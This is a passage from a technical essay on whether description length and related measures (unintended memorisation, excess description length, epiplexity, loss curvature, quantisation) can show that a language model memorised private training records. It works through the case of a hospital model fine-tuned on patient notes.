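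estimated memorisation = max(0, log<sub>2</sub> [*p*<sub>target</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)]).

The estimate is the number of bits by which the target model's code for the record is shorter than the reference model's, or zero if it isn't shorter. Computing it requires only one run of each model on the record.

The estimate, like the regret, is a difference between two upper bounds, so it isn't necessarily a bound itself. It can also miss a fact the model learned from a paraphrase, as can other tests of exact wording.

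### How much a model can store

Training on random strings avoids the problem of the reference model. The strings have no patterns to learn, so every bit a model saves is memorisation, and the researcher knows the exact probability of each string in advance. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on strings of 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains 64 × log<sub>2</sub> 2,048 = 704 bits. They trained each model for a million steps and subtracted its total loss in bits from the information content of the dataset.

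The models memorised small datasets almost completely. As the researchers added strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took that plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. It averaged 3.51 bits per weight for models trained in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 3.83 for models trained at 32 bits, so doubling the bits used to store each weight raised capacity by only 9%.

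At 3.51 bits per weight, a model with one million weights can store about 5,000 of these strings in full. If it trains on 50,000, it can store an average of only 70 of the 704 bits in each.

The figure of 3.6 bits does not hold in every experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels instead of random strings, using six model widths, eight dataset sizes and two random seeds. Capacity rose by 0.78 bits for each added weight. These models were tiny, and the smallest stored at most about 4,900 bits.

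*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained transformers on facts. They measured about two bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and one bit when each appeared 100 times. A capacity estimate therefore depends on the kind of data, the architecture and the length of training. It shows how much one training procedure stored, and a better one might store more.

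For the hospital, even the lowest of these figures leaves plenty of room for the notes. At 3.6 bits per weight, a nine-billion-weight model has a capacity of 32 billion bits, or 86,000 for each of the 378,035 notes. At 0.78 bits per weight, it would still have about 19,000 per note. Some of that capacity already holds what the model learned before fine-tuning, and nobody has measured capacity this way in a model this large, but an auditor could hardly argue that the notes didn't fit.

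### Memorisation per example and membership inference

In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, the data far exceed the model's capacity. A model with eight billion weights trained on ten trillion tokens has about 0.2 bits of capacity for every 64 training tokens. Morris and colleagues tested this regime by training models on deduplicated 64-token passages of web text. Unintended memorisation per passage rose with model size and fell as the dataset grew. With the largest datasets, the models completed unseen passages about as often as training passages, so the researchers attributed the successful extractions to generalisation.

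Some passages were far from this average. Seventeen of the 20 most strongly memorised passages contained text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which was rare in the mostly English data. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. A patient with a rare disease or an unusual name could be a similar outlier in a hospital's notes, so a low average is a poor measure of the risk to that patient.

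The researchers used the same experiments to derive a rule that predicts how well membership inference works, based on the ratio of capacity to dataset size. They fitted the rule to small models and tested it on two larger ones, choosing dataset sizes for which it predicted F1 scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. F1 combines the share of positive results that are correct with the share of members found. If half the records are members, tossing a coin gives an F1 of 0.5. The capacities per example in the table assume 3.6 bits per weight.

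| Weights | Training examples | Capacity per example | Predicted F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 171 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| 1.56 billion | 77 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.56 billion | 19 million | about 300 bits | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 124 million | 14 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | about 300 bits | 0.95 | 0.980 |

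The direction is right in every row, but the paper's statement that predictions are generally within 1.5 percentage points holds for only two of the six. In the middle of the range, where a forecast would be most useful, the rule was too high by 3.9 and 9.3 points. (The formula also seems to contain a misprint. With the printed constants, the predicted score approaches about 1.0 as the dataset grows, when it should approach 0.5.)

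### When the reference model is the wrong one

With real text, the estimate is only as good as the reference model. Suppose the hospital's model has memorised a phone number in a note and encodes the whole note in 300 bits. The best reference would be a model trained in the same way but without this note. Suppose that model needs 333 bits. The table shows what other references might give.

| Reference model | Bits for the note | Estimated memorisation |
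|---|---|---|
| Same training, without the note | 333 | 33 |
| Same training, with the note | 302 | 2 |
| Weaker at predicting medical text | 400 | 100 |
| Trained on another hospital's notes | 360 | 60 |
| Much stronger at predicting medical text | 280 | 0 |

A reference model that has seen the note may also have memorised the phone number, in which case the subtraction removes the bits the auditor is looking for. Morris and colleagues' reference for text could have this problem, because it was a large model whose training data included the target model's. Each passage was a tiny part of that data, so the reference probably memorised little of most passages, though there could be rare exceptions.

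A weaker reference has the opposite effect. It needs more bits for every medical note, so the estimate counts the target's better prediction of medical text as memorisation, even for notes the target never saw. A reference trained on another hospital's notes may predict general medical text equally well but not the local templates. In the example, the templates add 27 bits to the estimate, although they reveal nothing about the patient.

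The much stronger reference hides the target's memorisation of the phone number because it predicts the ordinary prose so well that its total description length is below the target's, even though it has not memorised the number. This probably contributed to a pattern in the experiments with text, where measured memorisation first rose with dataset size and then fell. Morris and colleagues explain that the target at first contains more information about its small training set than the reference does, and later predicts worse than the reference on average. An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing the two models on the sensitive words alone.

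Even a perfectly matched reference gives false positives when the auditor adds up many records, because the estimate replaces negative differences with zero. Suppose that on unseen notes the difference between the two code lengths follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20 bits. The estimate then averages about 8 bits per note, or about three million bits over 378,035 notes, even though neither model has memorised any of them. Auditors should therefore run the same calculation on notes that neither model has seen.

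The auditor must also choose what counts as the source. If the source is "notes from this hospital", the phone number of a patient who attends every week is a regular feature, and a good reference would predict it. If the source is "notes from hospitals like this one", the number is specific to the training data. The definition works with either, but an auditor concerned with privacy needs the second.

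*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) provides language models along with suitable reference models. The team trained standard models on a large English corpus, and trained "perturbed" versions the same way after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into the corpus. Each standard model can serve as a reference because it was not trained on the inserted texts. The eight main models each have either one billion or eight billion weights. The hospital's auditor would need a similar reference for the released model, and only someone with access to suitable training data could make one.

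### Regret and excess description length

Another way to divide the bits uses test loss, instead of a reference model, to measure how much of what a network learned also helps with unseen examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* to test whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or only brings out an ability it already had.

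Let *L*<sub>preq</sub> be the prequential code length of *n* training examples, and let *L*<sub>train</sub> and *L*<sub>test</sub> be the final network's average losses, in bits, on those examples and on fresh ones. The regret *R*, as Yang and colleagues define it, and the excess description length *E* are

*R* = *L*<sub>preq</sub> − *n* *L*<sub>train</sub>

*E* = *L*<sub>preq</sub> − *n* *L*<sub>test</sub>.

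Subtracting the second line from the first removes the prequential code length and leaves

*R* − *E* = *n* (*L*<sub>test</sub> − *L*<sub>train</sub>) = *n* × generalisation gap.

For example, suppose the prequential code for 10,000 examples takes 9,000 bits, and the final network has a training loss of 0.05 bits per example and a test loss of 0.40. The regret is 9,000 − 500 = 8,500 bits. The excess description length is 9,000 − 4,000 = 5,000 bits. The difference, 3,500 bits, is 10,000 times the 0.35-bit gap between test and training loss.

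The identity is exact if both quantities use the same prequential code and the same final network. The two papers compute the code differently. Donoway and colleagues count the bits for each batch just before the network first trains on it, while Yang and colleagues train on a growing set of blocks. Interpreting the result as 5,000 bits of general patterns and 3,500 bits of memorised detail is less certain than the identity itself.

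This separation works best for random labels. In the earlier example of 40,000 labels from ten classes, a network that memorises them all has a regret of about 133,000 bits. On average, its test loss can't be lower than the loss from guessing. If the two losses are equal, the excess description length is zero and the gap accounts for the whole regret. Donoway and colleagues state as a general result that random labels give an expected excess description length of zero, however long the network trains.

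However, that result requires the test loss to stay at the level of guessing, and a network that has memorised random labels may be confidently wrong about new ones. Suppose it gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. It encodes each memorised training label in 0.14 bits, but a new random label takes 6.0 bits on average, compared with 3.32 for guessing. If the prequential predictions stayed at guessing, the excess description length is about −107,000 bits, and *n* times the gap is 234,000 bits. The second figure can't be a count of memorised bits, because the labels contain only 133,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Donoway and colleagues allow for negative excess description lengths and give training far past the best stopping point as one cause.

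The division can also count personal data as a general pattern. If one patient's notes appear in both the training and test sets, memorising the patient's phone number lowers the loss on both. Keeping each patient's notes in the same set avoids this, as it does in the two-halves method. Conversely, a genuine medical rule about a rare disease may barely lower the average loss. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which saves Δ bits on a share π of examples lowers the average loss by only πΔ, so a rule that saves one bit on 1% of notes lowers it by 0.01 bits per note.

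For an auditor, the more serious difficulty is that a few memorised records barely change the average loss. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 notes has memorised 20 phone numbers of 33 bits each, or 660 bits in all. If the loss per note has a standard deviation of 50 bits, the average over 10,000 test notes has a standard error of 0.5 bits. Multiplying by *n*, the number of training notes, gives an uncertainty of 5,000 bits, far more than the phone numbers add. Measuring the loss on phone numbers alone would remove most of this noise. Donoway and colleagues similarly recommend scoring only the words that matter for the task, because otherwise the quick early gains from learning a format obscure the rest.

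### Epiplexity

Excess description length starts from a particular training run. Epiplexity, introduced in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, starts from the data source and asks how much structure an observer with limited computing power could learn from it. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to datasets and run within a time limit *T*. Let *P*\* be the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)],

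where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the average is over datasets *X* from the source. The epiplexity is the length of the best program, |*P*\*|. The second term, which the paper calls time-bounded entropy, is what remains unpredictable.

Epiplexity doesn't count one patient's phone number because the formula averages over datasets from the source. Writing the number into the program would add 33 bits, but it would help predict other datasets only if the same patient appeared in them. The paper gives randomly generated API keys, which are passwords for software, as an example of data with almost no learnable structure.

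The time limit matters because some data look random only to observers who can't do enough computation. Suppose a hospital's software produces a million bits of patient identifiers from a random 128-bit seed. The identifiers contain only 128 bits of information in Shannon's sense, and someone with unlimited time could try every seed. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, no efficient program can predict its output. The paper proves that such output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

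An experiment with cellular automata shows the same division in trained models. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict almost everything, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the models never learned to predict the output, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the data had both structure and randomness. The three rules are about equally short, so the length of the program that generated the data doesn't determine how much a model can learn from that data.

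To estimate epiplexity, the researchers train networks of different sizes and choose the one with the shortest total code for a given amount of computation. They measure the network's description length either by requential coding, which is two to ten times slower, or by the regret, which usually gives a figure several times larger. The regret is suitable only while training and test losses agree, and the paper warns that overfitting could make the difference between the two losses important. By the identity above, an overfitted network's regret includes *n* times its generalisation gap, which epiplexity is meant to leave out.

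Epiplexity separates learnable structure from randomness in a source, but it doesn't measure a model that somebody else has trained. The source's epiplexity is the same whether a network trained on its data memorised every API key or none. Like unintended memorisation, epiplexity also depends on what counts as the source. If every dataset from the source contains the same patients, their details are structure that a good program should store.

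### Loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues looked for the division in a model's weights by measuring curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in different directions. Earlier researchers had found that a small change to the right weights sharply raises the loss on a memorised example, so one might expect memorisation to lie in the directions of high curvature.

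Averaged over many examples, curvature is high along the directions that general mechanisms use and near zero along those that store memorised details, because each memorised example depends on its own directions. Suppose a shared direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, so its average is 1. A direction that stores one example might have a curvature of 100 for that example and zero for the other 999, so its average is 0.1.

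The full table of curvatures for a large model would be far too big to compute, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix *W* they took four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of ordinary text, about 20 million tokens, and record the inputs to the matrix and the gradients of the loss at its outputs.
2. Find the main directions *v*<sub>*j*</sub> in which the inputs vary, with strengths μ<sub>*j*</sub>, and the main directions *u*<sub>*i*</sub> of the gradients, with strengths λ<sub>*i*</sub>.
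3. Split *W* into components, one for each pair of directions, and estimate the curvature of each as λ<sub>*i*</sub>μ<sub>*j*</sub>.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

To test the method, Merullo and colleagues collected passages that OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, could recite from its training data. They then edited three of its layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature. Exact recitation of 48-token endings fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, which they hadn't used to choose the settings, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After a rival method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, the model could still recite 60% of the quotations.

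The cost to ordinary prediction was moderate. Perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 on general text. That is an increase of 0.26 bits per token. Other abilities suffered unevenly:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
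| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit therefore misclassifies some useful skills as memorisation. On a word problem about sheep, the edited model gave the same correct reasoning as before until the last line, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may have memorised sums individually, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for other text. In either case, the components involved have low average curvature, so curvature alone isn't enough to distinguish a private phone number from a rarely used general skill.

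Common facts caused the reverse error. The edit hardly changed accuracy on countries' largest cities, while accuracy on companies' chief executives, the rarest kind of fact tested, dropped by 78%. A patient's details that appear in hundreds of notes might likewise survive the edit, although they are just as private as details that appear once.

The separation was cleaner in an image classifier, where the researchers knew exactly what was memorised because they had given 10% of the training pictures random labels. After the edit, the classifier gave the false label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Part of the reason the separation is harder in language models may be that a general rule can predict the true label of a mislabelled picture but not a phone number.

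Unlike the other methods, this one works on a finished model without the training records or a reference model. But Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit, and they didn't measure code lengths. The size of the flat components also wouldn't show how many bits of personal data they contain, because they also hold arithmetic and rare public facts. An auditor can't assume the edited model is free of memorised text either. When the researchers tested it with altered prompts, the average length of the passages it recited exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect that further training could bring back more of the text.

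## Whether a long description shows memorisation

No method yet separates a model's memorised bits cleanly from the rest, so an auditor may be tempted to argue from the total:

1. A model that overfits stores information about its training examples.
2. Stored information takes up bits.
3. The hospital's model takes a great many bits to describe.
4. Therefore it has memorised its training examples.

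Steps 1 and 2 imply that if a model has memorised a lot, its description is long. Step 4 depends on the converse, that if a model's description is long, it has memorised a lot. That would follow only if memorisation were the only thing that could lengthen a description, but in language models several other things do too.

### The local learning coefficient

Urdshals and colleagues measured how the number of bits a language model needs changes during training. Their theory starts with all the weight settings near the trained ones that raise the loss by at most ε. As ε decreases, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

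Suppose a network has two weights, and its loss rises with the square of the distance from the best setting. The acceptable region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A network with *d* weights has λ = *d*/2 if its loss rises quadratically in every direction, and redundancy among the weights lowers λ.

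Singling out a region that fills a share ε<sup>λ</sup> of the whole space takes λ log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits, so each halving of the tolerance adds λ bits. The same reasoning gives a rule for quantisation, which means rounding the weights to a limited set of values. If the values are a distance *h* apart, rounding places the network in a cell of volume *h*<sup>*d*</sup>. The cell can't fit inside the acceptable region if its volume is larger, so the coarsest usable rounding has *h*<sup>*d*</sup> ≈ ε<sup>λ</sup>. Taking logarithms gives the bits needed per weight:

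*b*\* ≈ (λ/*d*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε).

For a network with 1,000 weights and a tolerance of 1/1,024, a coefficient of 100 gives one bit per weight, and a coefficient of 300 gives three.

The paper acknowledges that this argument is informal. A cube can have less volume than a long thin region and still stick out of it. The paper also proves that a code that sends a model and then *n* examples produces a message about λ log *n* longer than the ideal one, provided that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches their true source exactly.

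### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable there. For each checkpoint, they limited the weights to a range from −*m* to *m*, rounded them to evenly spaced values, and chose the *m* that gave the lowest loss. They then found the smallest number of values that kept the loss within 0.5 of the original. To estimate the coefficient, they sampled weight settings near the trained ones and measured how much higher the loss was on average.

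The estimated coefficient rose smoothly during training in all but the smallest models, and the number of levels needed grew with it. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line relating the two accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). Other loss tolerances gave similar curves. When the researchers compressed the models by factorising their weight matrices, later checkpoints were again mostly harder to compress, although the trend levelled off for the 6.9-billion-weight model.

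The close fit supports the formula less than it appears to. The researchers excluded the checkpoints that lay off the line. They also fitted a straight line between the coefficient and the number of levels, but the formula predicts one between the coefficient and the number of *bits*, and each added bit doubles the number of levels. And any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. The researchers note that plotting the levels against the training step gave curves much like those plotted against the coefficient.

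The estimates can't be converted into bits either, because they are only in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of weights. At a tolerance of 0.5, log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) is 1, so the formula would give a few hundred bits for an entire language model. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the problems with current estimates, and they use the coefficient only to compare checkpoints of the same model. But the rounding experiment, which doesn't depend on those estimates, shows that later checkpoints needed finer rounding.

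### Why learning also lengthens the description

Over these checkpoints, the Pythia models probably memorised some passages, but they also learned to predict English, computer code and much else. The checkpoints come from a single pass through the data, so most of the improvement in the loss was on text the models had not yet trained on. An auditor who applied the four-step argument to these checkpoints would nevertheless conclude that the models were memorising more and more.

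Urdshals and colleagues' theory predicts that a learner with more data will choose more complex solutions. If a solution has a loss of *L* on new data and a coefficient of λ, the total code length for *n* examples is approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 2.00 and a coefficient of 100, while a complex one has a loss of 1.99 and a coefficient of 500. In natural-logarithm units, the totals are:

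| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 201,151 | 204,756 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,001,382 | 1,996,908 |

The small gain in prediction outweighs the model's added complexity with a million examples, but not with 100,000. Since *L* is the loss on new data, this gain comes from predicting unseen examples better, and the more complex model needn't contain any particular training example.

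The study can't show how much of the growth came from general learning and how much from memorisation, because the researchers didn't measure how many training passages each checkpoint had memorised.

### Are longer-trained models harder to quantise?

Two 2024 studies, by Kumar et al. and Ouyang et al., reported that quantisation damages language models more when they are trained on more data. If this were true in general, the reason might be that these models store more in their weights and have less precision to spare.

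Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found a different main cause. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion weights and up to 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose early in training, then stayed roughly level for about ten trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply when the developers began to lower the learning rate at the end.

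The researchers then trained their own model, with 160 million weights, and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of data, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. The damage from quantisation was similar each time. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, damage grew with the amount of data. When they instead kept the rate constant and lowered it only at the end, damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and not at all in one with 160 million.

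Higher learning rates also made models easier to quantise, even when the unrounded models had about the same loss. Averaging the weights of several models helped too. The released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of two checkpoints, and rounding harmed it less than it harmed either checkpoint. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that as the learning rate falls, the loss comes to rise more steeply around the model's weights, so the same rounding error raises the loss more. They measured this increase in steepness in their own model.

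These results don't rule out some effect of the amount of data, and the researchers didn't test for memorisation. But they mean the auditor could see a high bit count simply because the hospital lowered the learning rate at the end of fine-tuning, which is standard practice. The Pythia models' learning rate also fell during training, which may partly explain why they needed more precision as training went on.

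How well quantisation works also depends on how rounding errors travel through a network. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, to a 4-bit format. Its average accuracy on six tests fell by only 0.43 percentage points. They also rounded an untrained copy with random weights. The rounding changed the weights by about the same amount in both networks, but by the last layer the error in the untrained network's internal signals was 5.5 times as large as in the trained one.

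In the trained model, the error each layer added tended to point against the error carried over from earlier layers, so the two partly cancelled. When the researchers removed this cancellation in the middle layers, the final error nearly tripled relative to the size of the signal. One model could therefore need more bits per weight than another that holds the same information, because it cancels errors less well.

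### How two measures of complexity can move in opposite directions

The precision that Pythia models needed rose during training, but Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that another measure of complexity, the QuBD score, fell as Pythia-1B learned and kept falling after the loss had levelled off. The QuBD score measures how irregular the weights look.

As in the grokking experiments, the two measures disagree because QuBD gives random weights its highest score, while lossy compression can discard them. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of 8 bits each. Before training, an exact description takes all 8,000 bits and a lossy one almost none. If training makes the weights regular enough to compress to 6,000 bits, and 2,000 of those affect the predictions, the exact description becomes 2,000 bits shorter and the lossy one about 2,000 bits longer.

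In real networks, many of the weights' digits stay random throughout training. In five image classifiers that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues examined, only about the top five of 16 bit planes had become noticeably more regular than random digits. Rounding the weights to between four and six bits caused no large drop in accuracy.

An auditor learns little from a report that a model's "complexity" rose during training unless the report names the measure. A lossy description length is closer to what the auditor needs, because memorised data can do harm only if it affects the model's predictions. But this measure also increases when the model learns something useful.

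### Rare cases and the need to memorise labels

The alternative explanations so far for a long description don't involve memorisation. In another body of theory, the extra bits do come from individual training examples, but a model can't be accurate without them.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data with a long tail, where many kinds of example are rare but together make up a substantial share. In any training set drawn from such data, some kinds appear exactly once. A learner can't tell from a single example whether others like it will turn up fairly often or almost never.

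For instance, suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes, each about one condition. Among the rarer conditions, 100 each occur in one note in 10,000, and another 10,000 each occur in one note in a million. On average, about 37 conditions from the first group and 99 from the second will appear exactly once. A model that ignores all 136 will do poorly on about 0.38% of future notes. Ignoring only the 99 rarest would affect just 0.01%, but the data doesn't show which ones they are. To do well on the 37, the model has to learn from the other 99 as well.

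Feldman's theorem makes this exact:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong).

Here τ is the average frequency in new data of a kind of example that appeared once in training. In the hospital example, τ is 0.0038/136, or about 0.000028.

Feldman also considers a standard long-tailed distribution, Zipf's law, with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten equally common classes, a model that only guessed the labels of these examples would get nine in ten wrong, which would raise its error by about seven percentage points. For comparison, the lowest possible error is about 15%.

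The theorem assumes that the learner has no advance information about how common each kind of example is and cannot infer the label of a single example from the others. Its conclusion is about average error over many possible problems of the same type. Not memorising adds significant error only if kinds that occur about once per training set make up a substantial share of the data. For continuous data such as pictures, the theorem also assumes that a correct answer on one example carries over to others of its kind. If labels may be wrong, memorising an observed label helps only if it is still the most likely one.

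Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). The memorised examples were mislabelled pictures, outliers, and correctly labelled but unusual pictures, and removing them from the training set significantly lowered accuracy on new pictures. Feldman and Zhang also found many pairs in which a model's accuracy on an unusual test picture depended on one similar training picture.

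### When a model must store irrelevant details

A label takes only a few bits, so Feldman's theorem doesn't require a model to store whole records. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) found tasks in which a model must store whole records to reach high accuracy.

In one task, each example is a string of *d* bits that belongs to a group. Every group fixes the values of a small set of positions, and the other positions are random. The model has to assign new strings to the right group. The fixed positions are easy to find when the model has seen many examples from a group, because their values never change. If it has seen only one, any position might be fixed, so it has to keep information about all of them, although most are irrelevant.

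The second task resembles text prediction. Each group has its own random reference string. A training example consists of the group's name and the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point and possibly containing errors, and the model must predict the next bit. Since a later question might concern any position, the model has to store nearly everything it saw. For a single group without errors in the strings, Brown and colleagues prove that a model whose error is within ε of the best possible must store at least

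((*d* + 1)/2) (1 − *h*(2ε)) bits,

where *h* is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. With *d* = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 430 bits out of an average of 500. If the strings contain errors, the model has to store those too, since a single copy doesn't show which bits are wrong.

The general theorem implies that, for both tasks, any sufficiently accurate model contains at least a fixed fraction of all the bits in the dataset, even for an observer who knows the data source exactly. Morris and colleagues call the number of such bits unintended memorisation. The theorem holds for any training method and any kind of model.

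The theorem assumes that the data source is unknown. If it were known, the learner could output the best classifier without using the data. The model must also be nearly as accurate as possible for the amount of data available. The groups must be independent, although Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the theorem to hold without independence. A large share of the examples must also come from groups that appear only once in the data. If there are as many examples as groups, and all groups are equally common, this share is about 37%. With twice as many examples it falls to about 14%, and with enough data it is practically zero.

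More data can therefore lead to a shorter description. Brown and colleagues show that, for some of their tasks, a model trained on enough data needs only about *n* log(*n*/ε) log *d* bits instead of *nd*. With *n* = 1,000, *d* = one million and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 330,000 bits instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors. Two models could be about equally accurate, yet one could have a description thousands of times longer because its developer had too few examples of each kind.

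Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out how quickly the need to memorise declines. They studied the simpler problem of deciding whether a point belongs to a given cluster or to the background. If the points have *d* dimensions and follow a bell curve around the cluster's centre, a model trained on *n* examples from the cluster must store about *d*/*n* bits that are specific to those examples. With 10,000 dimensions, this is on the order of 10,000 bits for one example and 1,000 bits for ten. In Brown and colleagues' task with fixed positions, the requirement falls much faster, as *d*/2<sup>2*n*</sup>, and is already about 156 bits with three examples. (These figures again ignore constant and logarithmic factors.)

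The additional examples must be different members of the same cluster. A second copy of the same note doesn't help a model tell the relevant details from the irrelevant ones. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, repeating a secret also made it easier to extract.

### How far the theorems reach

It is uncertain how well these theorems describe ordinary training data, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out. The survey also warns that memorising labels can harm a model when many of them are wrong. Experiments on language models have given mixed results on whether memorisation is harmful. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) lists studies that link memorisation to worse performance in logic, mathematics and programming, but also one in which memorising false labels did not harm factual reasoning. *Memorizing Long-tail Data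 Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features.

The theorems apply when a learner can't tell relevant details from irrelevant ones, so they don't justify keeping every private detail in the hospital's model. The hospital knows that a telephone number has no bearing on a diagnosis and can delete it before training. It can't as easily decide which of a patient's symptoms, habits or past illnesses will matter for the next patient with the same disease.

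Brown and colleagues prove that the model contains the information, but they don't prove that anyone could extract it. In separate experiments, they used simple attacks on small classifiers trained on artificial data and recovered, on average, more than 97% of the bits in the single examples.

### Testing a length alarm on invented models

Suppose an auditor flags any model whose description exceeds a fixed length. Invented models, whose contents are known, show when this flag would be misleading.

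Suppose one model has memorised a million numbers from a public phone book at 33 bits each, or 33 million bits in all. Another uses 20 million bits for grammar and style and 13 million for people's private messages. A test based on total description length cannot distinguish them, although only the second contains anything private. Counting only the memorised bits would give the phone-book model the higher score, because it has memorised more than twice as much. A reference model that also contained the phone book would remove those bits from the count, but the auditor would first have to decide that the phone book was harmless.

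Two hospitals might fine-tune the same base model on similar notes. If one also trains its model on a reference work with 100,000 facts about drugs and doses, at 20 bits each, that model's description becomes two million bits longer. Memorising 20 patients' telephone numbers would add only 660 bits to the other model's description, so an alarm triggered by length is far more likely to flag the better-informed model. No general rule predicts most of the drug facts, so a model has to memorise them. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) similarly gives the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example of useful memorisation. An auditor who penalised length would also give developers a reason to teach their models less medicine.

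Suppose only one patient in the training data has a particular rare disease, and the patient's note mentions an unusual rash, a recent trip abroad, a job and a home town. A model that links the rash to the disease may recognise the next case, which is the benefit Feldman's theorem describes. But one example isn't enough to establish whether the job and town also matter, so the model may store them too, and together they could identify the patient. If the alarm goes off because of what the model stored from this note, it has correctly detected that part of a record was memorised. But the auditor can't tell from the length whether the model kept only the link between rash and disease or enough to reveal who the patient was. To find out, the auditor would have to prompt the model about someone with that job in that town and see whether it names the disease.

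## Whether a short description shows that nothing sensitive was stored

An auditor might still hope to use a short description to show that a model stored nothing sensitive, even though a long description can't show that it did. This half of the proposal relies on the fact that a model that fits in *L* bits can't carry more than *L* bits of information about its training data.

### What the upper bound certifies

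The limit holds because the mutual information between a model and its training set is at most the model's entropy, which is at most its expected code length. If a training procedure never produces a model of more than 3,000 bits, its models contain at most 3,000 bits about their training sets, averaged over the datasets the source might have produced.

A counting argument gives a similar limit for a single model. A prefix code has at most 2<sup>*L*</sup> codewords of *L* bits or fewer, so a fixed decoding method can produce at most 2<sup>*L*</sup> different outputs from them. If the patients' secrets amount to *N* random bits, the chance that one of these outputs is the correct set of secrets is at most 2<sup>*L*−*N*</sup>. A random nine-digit identifier contains 29.9 bits, so 101 of them contain about 3,020. The chance that a 3,000-bit description reveals all 101 is less than one in 800,000.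 The argument assumes that the code, the decoding method and anything else the decoder uses, such as a public base model, do not depend on the secrets.

Neither version of the limit shows which records the bits came from. A model with 3,000 bits could hold three bits about each of 1,000 patients, or the complete identifiers of 100 patients and nothing about the other 900.

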